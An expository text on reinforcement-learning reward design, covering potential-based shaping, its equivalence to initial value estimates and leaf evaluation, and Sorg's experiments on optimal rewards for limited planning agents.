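The bonus for taking the queen would make a perfect chess program lose some games, and a perfect controller could hold the Acrobot arm just below the line forever to collect the reward for height. Potential-based shaping lets a designer give such hints without changing which policy is best. It works well for some agents but does nothing for others, so a designer may still need to risk another kind of reward.

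### How the added terms cancel

The designer gives each state s a score L(s). When the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′, its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = R_O(s, a, s′) + γL(s′) − L(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the added terms come to

[γL(s₁) − L(s₀)] + γ[γL(s₂) − L(s₁)] + γ²[γL(s₃) − L(s₂)]

Here γL(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²L(s₂). Only γ³L(s₃) − L(s₀) remains. For a path of H steps, the same cancellation leaves

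γᴴL(s_H) − L(s₀)

All paths from the current state share the term L(s₀). If the path goes on forever, γ is less than 1 and the scores are bounded, γᴴL(s_H) approaches 0 as H grows. If the task ends, the designer can set L to 0 in every state where it can end. Shaping then changes the return of every complete path from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

This makes the queen bonus safe. Suppose the chess designer gives a score of 0.2 to every unfinished position in which the opponent has no queen, and 0 to all other positions. With γ = 1, the program earns 0.2 when it takes the queen and loses that 0.2 when the game ends. In the earlier example, checkmating at once still returns 1, but taking the queen first now returns 0.2 + 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.90 on average instead of 1.10. A perfect program will therefore checkmate at once. When a program searches only four moves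 ahead in the middle of a game, its search doesn't reach the final −0.2, so the bonus still favors capturing the queen.

With γ = 1, the bonuses over a round trip from s sum to L(s) − L(s) = 0, so an agent can't accumulate bonus reward by going in circles. With a cruder bonus, an agent riding a simulated bicycle did collect reward this way.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the general theorem in 1999. Any policy that is optimal with a reward of this form is also optimal with the original reward, as Wiewiora states it in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003). Sorg describes the form as necessary as well as sufficient. It is necessary if the guarantee must hold in every environment, but other additions can also be harmless in a particular task. For example, if the program gets a plain bonus of 0.05 for a queen and keeps it at the end of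 the game, checkmating is still best in this position, because 0.05 + 0.90 is less than 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the reward changes that keep a given task's optimal policies.

The theorem is about optimal policies, so it doesn't determine what shaping does for an agent that can't find one.

### A head start for a learner

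For a Q-learning agent, shaping has the same effect as better starting estimates. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping rewards and starts all its estimates at zero. The other receives only the literal reward, but starts its estimate for every action in state s at L(s).

Suppose both learners move from a state with a score of 2 to one with a score of 3 and receive no literal reward, with a learning rate of 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The learner with shaping gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its estimate rises by 0.07, from 0 to 0.07. The other learner's estimate starts at 2 and moves a tenth of the way towards 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it also rises by 0.07, to 2.07. Wiewiora proved that the changes stay equal after any sequence of shared experiences, so the two estimates for an action in state s always differ by the score L(s).

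This difference is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare. The two learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between estimates. Most learners do, including those that usually pick the action with the highest estimate and occasionally pick one at random. Wiewiora concluded that a designer whose agent keeps a table of estimates should just write the scores into the table. He thought shaping might still be useful in tasks with continuous states, since L can use details that the agent's representation leaves out.

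If L is 10 everywhere and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 at every step. Taking 0.1 off every reward therefore has the same effect as starting all the estimates 10 points higher. So the constants that Sorg added to the literal reward in the worms-and-fish simulation were a simple form of shaping. His designed reward beat the best of them, but he didn't try scores that varied from state to state. Scores that increased along the way to the pond might have saved as much learning time without penalising worms or fish.

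A poor choice of L can also slow the agent down. Wiewiora notes that if a learner's estimates start too low, the time it takes to first reach a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates start too high and the environment is deterministic, the time grows only polynomially.

In either case, the starting estimates lose their effect as the agent learns, so they can't replace the lasting bonus that the bird with hidden food needed.

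### Scoring the states where a search stops

Shaping can fully make up for a short planning depth. In the corridor with food on square 5, let L(s) = s and γ = 1. Each move to the right earns 1 and each move to the left costs 1. An agent that looks k moves ahead sees an added total of L(s_k) − L(s₀), so it picks the plan that ends furthest to the right, unless it can already see the food. It reaches the food in 5 moves at every planning depth from 1 up, just as it did with the bonus for new squares. (Scoring the squares s − 5, which gives the food a score of 0, would produce exactly the same rewards.)

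Chess programmers have long done much the same thing. Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 that a program should search a limited number of moves ahead and then estimate how good each final position is. This estimate is called a *leaf evaluation* because the final positions are the leaves of the tree of possible futures. If L(s) is the estimate, a plan of H steps is worth its literal return plus γᴴL(s_H). Shaping gives the plan the same value minus L(s₀).

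The two values differ only by L(s₀), the score of the agent's current state, which is the same for every plan it compares. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) conclude in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that shaping and leaf evaluation are effectively equivalent. They caution that the result doesn't necessarily hold for every approximate planner, though it holds for those they tested.

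If a planner's only limitation is its search depth, the ideal leaf evaluation is V*(s), the return that the best policy would earn from the leaf onwards. In the example of the short-sighted vacuum cleaner, the best policy collects 4 grams on average from the hall onwards, and nothing more from the kitchen once the robot has the gram there. Adding these values to the immediate rewards, the robot values the kitchen at 1 + 0 and the hall at 0 + 4, so it goes to the hall.

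The same reasoning applies to any planner that considers every possible outcome, weights each by its correct probability and stops at a fixed depth. One step before the leaves, the planner adds the next reward to the best return available afterwards, which gives the true value of each action. It then uses these values one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The agent therefore acts optimally at any depth of 1 or more, and no other reward can do better.

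The foraging birds with a short planning depth and a correct model were planners of this kind, so ideal scores for their situations would have done at least as well as the recency reward. A short planning depth alone therefore never requires a designer to change which policy is best. But finding V* is about as hard as solving the task.

### Why scores can't correct a wrong model

An agent that plans without a depth limit but has a wrong model gets no help from shaping. Let V_m(π) be the discounted return that the agent's model m predicts for a policy π, starting from the current state s₀. If the designer adds shaping, the model predicts

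V_m(π) + γᴴE_m[L(s_H)] − L(s₀)

where E_m is the average over the paths that the model considers possible. As H grows, the middle term vanishes and V_m(π) − L(s₀) remains. Every policy loses the same L(s₀), so the agent chooses the same one as before. The terms cancel separately on each imagined path. It therefore makes no difference how likely the model considers a path to be, or whether the path exists in reality.

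In the Dark Room, suppose the designer tries to keep the bird out by giving the "dark" reading a score of −10 and everything else 0. With γ = 0.99, the bird receives 0.99 × (−10) = −9.9 for entering the room. If it leaves on the next step, it receives 0 − (−10) = 10, which is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 when it decides whether to enter. These two rewards cancel, so the bird keeps going into the room. The penalty for model error works because no later reward cancels it.

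The bird that couldn't see its worm also planned without a depth limit, so fixed scores for its observations would have cancelled out in the same way. Both birds needed a reward that changed which policy looked best to them.

Shaping could still help a bird with a wrong model if the bird planned less deeply. A bird that looked only one step ahead in the Dark Room would count the score of the next square but not the later refund, so it would take the detour if the scores increased along it. When the scores are good but the bird's model is bad, a designer may be better off with a shallow planner than a deep one.

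### Errors inside the search

Many planners can't consider every outcome even a few steps ahead, so they sample. In Sparse Sampling, which Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, the planner draws C possible next states from its model for each action, then repeats this for each of those states, down to a fixed depth. With four actions and C = 2, it draws 8 states at the first step, 64 at the second and 512 at the third. A search ten steps deep would need more than a billion states.

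Small samples give noisy estimates. Suppose a move lands the agent in a pit one time in ten. A planner that samples the move twice will estimate the risk as zero 81 per cent of the time, and otherwise as one half or one.

Sampling also makes the planner overestimate values. If two moves each return 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, both are worth 0.5. But the planner uses the higher of its two estimates as the value of the position, and with two samples of each move, the higher estimate averages about 0.69. This happens at every level of the tree, so the error builds up as the planner searches deeper.

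A perfect leaf evaluation accounts only for what would happen after the search stops, so it cannot correct these errors, which arise earlier. A more general reward can address them during the search. For example, the designer can penalize the risky move itself. The planner then counts the penalty every time it considers the move, whether or not a sample lands in the pit.

UCT, the method in the Atari experiments, avoids building the whole tree. At each step of a simulated path, it tries the action with the highest value of

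Q(s, a, d) + c√(ln n(s, d) / n(s, a, d))

Q(s, a, d) is the average return so far from taking action a in state s at depth d. The counts n are how often the simulations have reached the state at that depth and how often they have tried the action there. The constant c scales the second term, which makes UCT keep testing actions it has rarely tried. This term affects only which actions the planner simulates, not the returns it records for them, so it isn't a reward.

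UCT's averages include early simulations in which it tried bad moves. Suppose an opening move allows two follow-ups, one that earns 1 and one that earns nothing. The opening move is worth 1, because the agent would choose the good follow-up, but after one simulation of each its average is only 0.5. If another opening move reliably earns 0.6, UCT will rank it above the better move. After eight more simulations with the good follow-up, the better move's average rises to 0.9 and UCT ranks it first. Sorg and colleagues call this error *search control bias*. It is worse on long paths because they have more steps where an early simulation can go wrong.

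A bonus of 0.2 for the undervalued opening move would correct the choice even after two simulations. A score of 1 for the state where the good follow-up ends would also correct it, by raising the average from 0.5 to 1. But every other path that ends in that state would get the same score, including paths that UCT already values correctly.

### Two paths to the same state

Sorg and colleagues turn this limitation into a proof that general rewards can express preferences that shaping can't. Consider two paths from state s₁ to state s₃, one through s₂ and the other through s₄, with the same actions and a literal return of 0 on both. With shaping, both paths return

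γ²L(s₃) − L(s₁)

The scores of s₂ and s₄ cancel, so no choice of L can make the agent prefer one path to the other. A general reward can, by giving 1 for the step into s₂ and 0 for the step into s₄.

The proof shows that the larger set of rewards contains something new, but not that a designer would ever want it. A preference between two equally good paths is useless to a perfect planner but useful to one that tends to misjudge one of the paths. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

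### The Marble Maze

The first test, by Sorg and colleagues, used random five-by-five mazes with 8 pits and with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The designer's reward is 1 each time the agent reaches the goal. Reaching the goal or falling into a pit sends the agent back to the start. One move in five takes the agent sideways instead. The shortest route takes 8 moves, so no agent can average more than a reward of 0.125 per step.

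The researchers ran Sparse Sampling with only two samples per action, at planning depths from 1 to 4. They compared three kinds of help:

- a general reward, with a separate adjustable number for every combination of state, action and next state, which they tuned by the gradient method that adjusted the birds' rewards
- a leaf evaluation with one number per state, tuned in the same way
- a leaf evaluation that the agent learned by estimating the true value of each state

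At every depth, the general reward beat both leaf evaluations over 100 trials, and its agents came close to optimal behaviour. With the literal reward alone, deeper search worked better. But when the planner used the exact values V* as its leaf evaluation, looking 1 step ahead worked better than looking 3 steps ahead, because searching past exact values only adds sampling errors.

In the UCT experiment, moves always succeeded, which removed the sampling noise but left the bias from bad early simulations. The agent simulated 100 paths before each move. Leaf evaluations helped less with 15-step paths than with 5-step paths, while the general rewards led to nearly optimal behaviour at every length tested. At 5 steps, the tuned leaf evaluation also did better than the exact values, so the best leaf scores for an imperfect planner can differ from the true ones.

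But the general reward had far more adjustable numbers than the leaf evaluations. Like the 324 numbers in the foraging world, they could be set to determine every move, making planning unnecessary. Sorg's example is a reward of 0 for the desired action in each state and −1 for every other action. The maze results show that general rewards can get good behaviour out of a poor planner, but not how much of this came from correcting the planner's errors and how much from making the planner unnecessary.

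### Othello

Sorg's experiment with Othello is a fairer comparison, because both kinds of reward had the same 64 adjustable numbers. Othello is also a much larger problem, with about 10²⁸ possible positions, so no table could list the right move for each.

Two players take turns placing black and white pieces on a 64-square board and turning over pieces they trap. The player with more pieces at the end wins. The designer of the black player gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. Sorg gave each square a weight. A position's score L is the total weight of the squares with black pieces minus the total weight of the squares with white pieces.

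With shaping, the black player's reward is R_O + L(s′) − L(s). The general reward omits the subtraction, so it is R_O + L(s′). Suppose a corner has a weight of 0.5 and black holds it for the last 10 positions of a simulated path. The corner adds 0.5 to the general reward at each of those positions, for a total of 5, but with shaping it adds 0.5 only once, when black takes it. Taking the corner earlier therefore increases the total general reward but makes no difference to the total with shaping.

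Both players used UCT with 100 simulations per move and the same planning depth. They were about equal before tuning. Sorg then tuned black's weights over 50,000 games, while white kept the literal reward. He compared the general reward with several leaf evaluations, including one learned from a million games of self-play.

| Planning depth in turns | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | The general reward is no better than the leaf evaluations |
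| 16, about a quarter of a game | The general reward beats every leaf evaluation |
| 32, about half a game | No statistically clear difference between the best general reward and the best leaf evaluation |

Sorg expected the result at depth 2, because scoring each position on such short paths is almost the same as scoring only the last one.

Players trained at different depths faced different opponents, so Sorg also tested two of them against the same white player, which looked 2 turns ahead. The black player with a depth of 16 and the general reward averaged 0.94 points per game, while the one with a depth of 2 and the self-play leaf evaluation averaged 0.88. Part of the deeper player's lead may come from its extra depth, so the comparison at depth 16, where only the rewards differed, is better evidence for the general reward.

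When black learned its leaf evaluation by estimating the true values of positions, the evaluation helped at first but got worse with more training at depths 16 and 32. The rewards tuned by the gradient method improved steadily in all three experiments, whether or not they had the shaping form. Sorg suspects that the value estimates got worse because they were learned without regard to how the planner would use them. The gradient method judged the weights by how well the player did with them.

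At depth 32, the general reward ended training ahead of all the leaf evaluations, but only because the one based on value estimates had been getting worse since about the 15,000th game. At its peak, that evaluation was statistically level with the best general reward. Sorg acknowledges that the experiment therefore does not support his claim that general rewards are better.

He suggests that with paths of 32 turns, 100 simulations leave the planner's estimates too biased for either kind of reward to correct. He expected the advantage to return with more simulations, and perhaps with a more detailed description of the board than one weight per square, but he tested neither. If he is right, general rewards beat leaf evaluation in UCT only when the planner's errors are large enough to matter but small enough for the rewards to correct.

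## How much of the gain is the designer's own knowledge

Before the worms-and-fish agent's scored run, Sorg ran copies of it through the same lifetime many times and kept the reward that worked best. An agent with this reward then outscored one with the literal reward, for which the trial runs had supplied only a constant. A sceptic could call this comparison unfair because the designer learned from the trial runs that fishing is worthwhile in a long life, built that knowledge into the reward, and then attributed the gain to the reward.

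The sceptic is right that an agent with a tuned reward benefits from experience and computation that the literal agent never had. This doesn't matter under Sorg's definitions, because ignorance of the environment counts as a limit. A reward that supplies missing knowledge therefore mitigates a limit just as much as one that makes up for shallow planning. But a designer can't tell from the definitions whether the knowledge had to be supplied through a reward. A better map or a list of instructions might have helped as much.

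### How much a search can tell an agent

The number of candidate rewards in the search limits how much information the chosen reward could give the agent. Sorg chose among 59,319 candidates for the worms-and-fish world. Picking one of them conveys less information than 16 yes-or-no answers, which can distinguish 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. A complete policy for that world specifies one of six actions for each of 36 squares, both with and without a worm in hand. There are 6⁷² such policies, so picking one takes about 186 yes-or-no answers. The reward therefore can't have contained the route to the pond in any detail, and the agent worked it out during its life.

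A few answers can still make a large difference. At a lifetime of 30,000 steps, the agent with the designed reward lives on fish and the agent with the literal reward lives on worms, and a single yes or no would settle which is better. The count also leaves out what the designer knew before the search began. Sorg ruled out an enormous number of useless rewards just by deciding that the reward should depend on what the agent had just eaten, and not on, say, its row in the grid.

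The comparison is fairer if the literal agent also benefits from the trial runs. Singh and colleagues partly did this in their 2009 experiments with hungry and thirsty creatures. For every reward, including the purely fitness-based ones, they tried several learning rates and exploration rates and used the best result.

Another way is to skip trial runs and let the agent learn its reward during its lifetime. The foraging birds that adjusted their rewards after every step did this, and they still beat birds that kept the literal reward. They did have some outside help, because Sorg tried many settings of the adjustment method for each planning depth and reported the best. The birds therefore started life with a well-chosen learning rate, but with no information from anyone about where to go.

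### A policy disguised as a reward

At the other extreme, the whole gain comes from the designer's knowledge. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner has worked out the best action for every situation in her house. She gives the robot a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for any other. The robot will follow her policy exactly whether it looks one move ahead or ten, even if its map of the house is badly wrong. Wherever it expects its moves to lead, the rewards for following the policy add up to 0, and any departure lowers the total by at least 1.

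This robot maximises its reward perfectly well, but its owner has done all the planning, so any gain over the literal reward comes from her.

Sorg proves a more general result that also covers partly random policies. His agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(τQ), where Q is the score that planning gives the action and τ sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. Suppose a designer wants the robot to go to the hall 80 per cent of the time and to the kitchen 20 per cent. The hall must be four times as likely, so its score must be higher by (ln 4)/τ, which is about 0.014 with τ = 100, the value Sorg used for his birds. The designer can produce these scores with the method that cancelled the missing wall on the bird's map, provided the reward has a separate number for every action in every situation.

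An agent of this kind has some chance of taking any action, so a reward can make an action very unlikely but can't rule it out. This hardly matters in practice, because with τ = 100, a score difference of 0.1 makes the better action about 22,000 times as likely as the worse one. Sorg adds that the result extends to policies that depend on the agent's whole history, so a reward could even determine how an agent explores and learns.

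The theorem is good news for designers who like rewards, because they can get practically any behaviour from a reward-driven agent. It also supports the sceptic, because if a reward can reproduce any list of instructions, an agent's success with some reward is no evidence that the reward did anything a list of instructions couldn't.

Sorg describes the choice as a scale that runs from telling an agent what to do to telling it how to do it. A reward of 1 for reaching the exit of a maze, and 0 for everything else, specifies only what to do. Almost any route could be the best one, depending on where the walls are, so the agent has to work out the route itself. The 0 and −1 reward specifies exactly how to do it. Most useful rewards lie in between. The queen bonus gives a chess program the knowledge that queens are worth having, but the program still has to find out how to win one. A designer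 can stay closer to the "what" end of the scale when the agent is less limited.

### Why not write the program directly?

If the designer is free to go all the way to the "how" end, it isn't obvious why the agent should have a reward at all. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) gives a standard that doesn't require one, as Sorg explains. The *bounded-optimal* agent for a particular machine is the program with the highest expected return, judged by the designer's preferences, among all the agent programs that the machine can run. It may contain a planner and a reward, or it may be a set of special rules.

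The best reward-driven program for that machine can't beat the bounded-optimal program, which is the best of all the programs the machine can run, including reward-driven ones. Sorg accepts this, but answers that his theorem makes finding the best reward equivalent to finding the bounded-optimal program, given a suitable planner and a large enough set of candidate rewards.

That answer is weaker than it seems, because the theorem covers an agent's behaviour but not the computation needed to produce it. If the best program for a small robot needs all of its memory, there is no room for a planner and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The designer can save room by cutting the planner down to one step. But a one-step planner looks up the reward for each action and takes the highest, so its reward is effectively a policy table. Sorg himself points out that a designer could move all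 of an agent's computation into its reward, and that later work should count the reward's computation, since the same machine usually runs both the agent and its reward.

So the case for rewards has to be practical. A designer has limited time to search, and a good reward may be easier to find than a good program.

The birds that adjusted their own rewards are a direct test of this. Sorg's method extends OLPOMDP, an older algorithm by Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter that adjusts a policy without any planning. At a planning depth of 1 the two methods are the same, because the bird's choices depend only on its reward table. The depth-1 bird can therefore represent a designer who skips the planner and improves the behaviour directly.

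When the birds could learn a correct model, this direct approach came last. After the same amount of experience, birds that looked further ahead collected more worms. The difference was especially clear with the four recency weights. These are far too few to specify a good policy, but the deeper planners still did well with them, so most of what they needed must have come from planning.

When the map left out the walls, the direct approach performed best. It is therefore better to put the designer's knowledge into a reward than into a policy when the agent can add something, such as a good model or time to learn one. Otherwise, the designer might as well write the instructions directly.

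### The same reward in a different place

Sorg also argues for rewards because they adapt. A reward affects behaviour through the agent's model of its surroundings, so when the surroundings change and the model changes with them, the behaviour should change too. Fixed instructions and fixed scores for states stay the same.

The six-square corridor shows the difference. Take the agent that looks one move ahead, and let it start on square 5 with the food on square 0. The table compares the average number of moves it needs with the number it needed the other way round:

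| What the designer supplied | Start on 0, food on 5 | Start on 5, food on 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reward only | 21 | 21 |
| 0 for moving right, −1 for moving left | 5 | Never gets there |
| Shaping with scores that rise to the right | 5 | Never gets there |
| Bonus for every new square | 5 | 5 |

The instruction to go right and the scores that rise to the right both keep the agent against the wall at square 5, so the designer's knowledge of where the food was now hurts the agent. The bonus for new squares also builds in knowledge that the food is somewhere the agent hasn't been yet, but this is true in both corridors.

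The drawback of this flexibility is that a reward works only through planning or learning, which take time and computation, whereas instructions work at once.

Sorg tested the argument by swapping the rewards he had tuned for the Dark Room and for Windy World. He also tried a third reward with rounded weights. These are the average numbers of worms per step:

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on model error | Weight on seldom-tried actions | Dark Room | Windy World |
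|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for the Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Tuned for Windy World | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

Fine tuning the reward to each world evidently mattered little. In the Dark Room, the reward designed for Windy World did as well as the Dark Room's own. In Windy World, the bird got 3 per cent fewer worms with the Dark Room's reward than with Windy World's own, but kept about 95 per cent of the gain over the literal reward.

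This counts against the suspicion that the tuned rewards simply encoded policies. None of the three weights refers to a particular square, and the trouble spots in the two worlds are in different places. The reward mostly contains knowledge about the bird, namely that its model has blind spots and that it does better when it avoids them. That remains true in a different world, as long as the bird keeps the same kind of model.

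Still, a test in two worlds of nine squares each can't prove much, and Sorg calls the result "a small and preliminary illustration". Both worlds have the same bird and food, and in both the model's mistakes are about where the bird will end up. Sorg also didn't carry a policy or a set of scores from one world to the other, so the test doesn't show that rewards transfer better than policies or scores do.

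The weights may also depend on how easy worms are to get, which is about the same in both worlds. In the earlier example, the weights made it worthwhile for the bird to take a detour of one or two steps to avoid a step in the dark. If worms took ten times as long to find, the bird would earn only a tenth as much from eating per step, on average. The same weights would then justify a detour of about 15 steps, although the dark room would waste no more of the bird's time than before. A convincing test would need worlds that differ in features such as how long worms take to find.

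### Natural selection as the designer

Animals face unfamiliar surroundings all the time. Natural selection shaped their inborn rewards over many generations and in many places, none of which was exactly where a given animal now lives. In 2010, Singh and colleagues developed this idea. They scored each inborn reward by the average fitness of the animals that had it, over a range of environments. They proposed that the inborn reward should capture what all the environments have in common, and that each animal should learn the rest for itself.

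Their creatures that needed food and water already fitted this description. Food and water were in two of the four corners, in one of 12 possible arrangements that stayed fixed for a creature's whole life. The reward could depend on hunger and thirst but not on location. The best reward therefore reflected the designer's knowledge that thirst is bad, but each creature had to find the water itself.

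In a second experiment, a creature lives on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners, so there are six possible arrangements. A closed box always contains food. When the creature opens it, the food stays for one step and then escapes, so the creature has to eat immediately. An open box has a 10 per cent chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals the creature eats.

In one version, the creature lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. Nothing it did during that time could raise its fitness, so a reward based on fitness alone stayed constant and gave it nothing to learn from. Singh and colleagues searched through 54,000 rewards for the one with the highest average fitness. The best one gave a hungry creature a slightly higher reward when a box opened. Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives playing with empty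 boxes. When the food arrived, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

They also learned to run back and forth between the boxes. An open box takes 10 steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer. Creatures with the best fitness-based reward tended to wait beside one box instead. Some rewards made the creatures keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those creatures spent their time opening boxes instead of eating.

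The sceptic is partly right about this result. Nothing in the first 10,000 steps could have taught a creature that boxes would matter later, so that knowledge must have come from the search. But the gain also depended on the creature learning where its own boxes were, which the search couldn't have supplied because the locations varied from life to life. A programmer could presumably have hand-coded the whole behaviour for a world this simple, by making the creature visit every corner, remember the boxes and walk between them. That gets harder as environments become more varied.

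Real animals also seem to have inborn rewards for behaviour that benefits them only later. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. On this view, a rat explores because exploring has led to food before. Singh and colleagues review the evidence that led most psychologists to abandon this view. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to explore. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. Exploring also stays appealing when no food or other original reward follows it, whereas a learned reward would fade.

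An inborn reward is most useful where learning from experience is dangerous. Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels's *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), as Sorg summarises it, uses the example of people who stay afraid of a snake after being told that it is harmless. People can mistake a dangerous snake for a harmless one, and the mistake may kill them before they can learn from it.

Such a fear can benefit a person, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose handling a harmless snake is worth 1 to him and a fatal bite is worth −1,000. He has identified the snake as harmless and thinks the chance of a mistake is 1 in 10,000, so handling it seems to be worth about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In fact people make this mistake 1 time in 100, so handling it is really worth about 1 − 10 = −9. An inborn dislike of handling snakes that outweighs the 0.9 will stop him. He loses a little whenever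 the snake really is harmless, and he keeps feeling a fear that his own beliefs don't justify.

Accurate beliefs about his own mistakes would have served the frightened man just as well, but he has no safe way to get them. His fear passes on information that came from the deaths of other people over many generations. The sceptic would be right that this gives him an advantage over a fearless man who must find out for himself, and that advantage is the reason to have the fear.

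Singh and colleagues searched their lists of candidate rewards exhaustively instead of simulating mutation and inheritance. Their results show which of those rewards would produce the fittest creatures in these worlds, but not whether natural selection would find them.

### Rewards as a store of learned knowledge

A computer can also build up knowledge in a reward over many simulated lives. Sorg describes an early version of this by George Konidaris and Andrew Barto from 2006. Their system learned from a sequence of related tasks how promising different kinds of situation were, and used potential-based shaping to pass this knowledge to the agent in each new task.

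In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) used a program to learn a more general reward. Over many agent lifetimes, the program adjusted this reward to increase how much of the task's original reward the agent earned in a whole lifetime. In small test worlds, the learned reward came to contain knowledge about when to explore and when to stick with what the agent had already found.

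They also compared the learned rewards with methods that carry over a policy, a comparison missing from the swap between the Dark Room and Windy World. The learned rewards held up better when the researchers changed the kind of agent or the way the environment responded to its actions. For example, if someone reverses a robot's steering, a stored policy will turn it away from the charging dock. A reward for reaching the dock is still as good as before, and the robot only has to learn to steer again.

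## What it costs to design a separate reward

Designing a separate reward takes more work than keeping the literal one, which the designer already needs to judge the agent. The designer has to choose the features the new reward can depend on, such as hunger or the time since the last visit, and then find good weights for them. The machine also has to calculate this reward while the agent plans or learns. Because the best reward depends on the agent, the designer may have to repeat the work when the agent changes.

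Suppose N agents will each use the new reward for one lifetime. Each earns g more for the designer than it would have earned with the literal reward. Calculating the reward costs c per lifetime and designing it costs D, all in the same units. The reward pays for itself if

N(g − c) > D

A positive net gain, N(g − c) − D, isn't enough to justify a separate reward, because the designer could have spent the same effort on a deeper search, a better model or a better learning rate. The net gain must also exceed that of the best of those alternatives. Sorg left this comparison to future work, and his experiments mostly measure g and leave out D.

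### The price of an exhaustive search

The worms-and-fish simulation shows how large D can get. Sorg's search covered 59,319 candidate rewards, with 39 values for each of three numbers. Testing each candidate takes at least one simulated life, so with the longest lifetime of 50,000 steps, the search would take at least about 3 billion steps.

By the earlier rough estimate, the best reward saves the agent about 6,000 steps of learning in a long life. If a simulated step uses as many resources as a real one, the search breaks even after about 494,000 lives. If a simulated step uses a thousandth as many, it breaks even after about 494. The search may make sense for a factory that will install the same program in thousands of robots, but hardly for someone building a single robot.

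The designer could avoid some of the computation. The agent doesn't know how long it will live, so a single run of 50,000 steps also gives its score at every shorter lifetime. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor doesn't change what this agent does, so the designer can fix the largest in magnitude at 1 or −1, which leaves 39³ − 37³ = 8,666 candidates. Trying five values per number instead of 39 would leave only 125 candidates, though such a coarse grid may miss the best reward. But each additional feature multiplies the number of candidates, so a fourth number with 39 values would raise the full total from 59,319 to 2.3 million.

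### The price of looking further ahead

In the foraging world, a designed reward sometimes improved the bird's performance as much as two more steps of look-ahead. The bird has five actions: four moves and eating. If it works through every sequence of actions separately, it must consider 5⁴ = 625 sequences to look four steps ahead and 5⁶ = 15,625 to look six. The two extra steps multiply the work by 25, so a reward that replaces them appears to save a lot of computation.

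But many of those sequences lead to the same situation, and the best return from a situation with three steps left doesn't depend on how the bird got there. A planner can therefore use *dynamic programming*, which works out the best return from every situation with one step left, then uses those results for two steps left, and so on. Each extra step adds one pass through the same few hundred combinations of situation and action, so going from four steps to six makes the calculation 50 per cent longer instead of 25 times longer.

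In a world this small, the designer would do better to let the bird look eight steps ahead, where the literal reward already works perfectly, than to spend thousands of trial steps tuning a separate reward. Othello has too many positions for any program to search them all, so looking further ahead still takes a lot of computation, and a separate reward is more likely to be worth the effort of designing it.

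### Evolving a reward

In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) replaced the exhaustive search with *genetic programming*. The computer starts with a population of short programs that each calculate a reward from the agent's situation. It tests agents with each program, keeps the programs whose agents do best, and alters and combines those to make new ones.

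Niekum tried this on the simulated creature that needs food and water. When the programs could use only hunger and thirst, evolution found a reward that produced fitter creatures than the best reward on the list Singh and colleagues searched, because evolution wasn't restricted to a grid of values. When the programs could also use the creature's position, the search lagged for about ten generations and then found a slightly better reward.

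Niekum also added useless inputs, either two or four random whole numbers from 0 to 4. A table with a separate reward for every combination of inputs would become 25 times as large with two of these and 625 times as large with four. Evolution slowed only a little, so it seems to have found rewards that didn't depend on them. That would save a designer much of the work of choosing features. But these were early results from one small world, and he compared the fitness of the creatures, not the number of simulated lives each search had used.

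### Adjusting the reward during a single life

The method that adjusted the foraging birds' rewards doesn't need a population or a list of candidates. Sorg and colleagues call it PGRD, for Policy Gradient for Reward Design. A planner turns a reward into behaviour by a known procedure, so a program can calculate how a small change in a reward weight would change the probability of each action. PGRD repeats these steps throughout the agent's life:

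1. The agent plans with its current reward weights θ, which gives each available action a score Q(a).
2. It picks an action at random, with probabilities μ(a) proportional to e^(τQ(a)), where τ sets how strongly it favours high scores.
3. It observes what happens and receives the designer's reward r.
4. It calculates how much a small increase in each weight would have raised the probability of the action it took, in proportion to that probability: g = τ[∇Q(a) − Σ μ(b)∇Q(b)], where the sum runs over all the available actions b.
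5. It adds the result to a fading record of its recent actions: z ← βz + g.
6. It adjusts the weights: θ ← θ + α(rz − λθ).
7. It updates any memory that the reward uses, such as when it last took each action.

∇Q(a) has one entry for each weight. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each entry is the discounted total of that feature that the agent expects to collect by taking action a and then following its best plan. The planner can compute this total while it adds up the rewards. α sets the size of the adjustments, β sets how slowly the record fades, and λ shrinks the weights towards zero so that they can't grow without limit.

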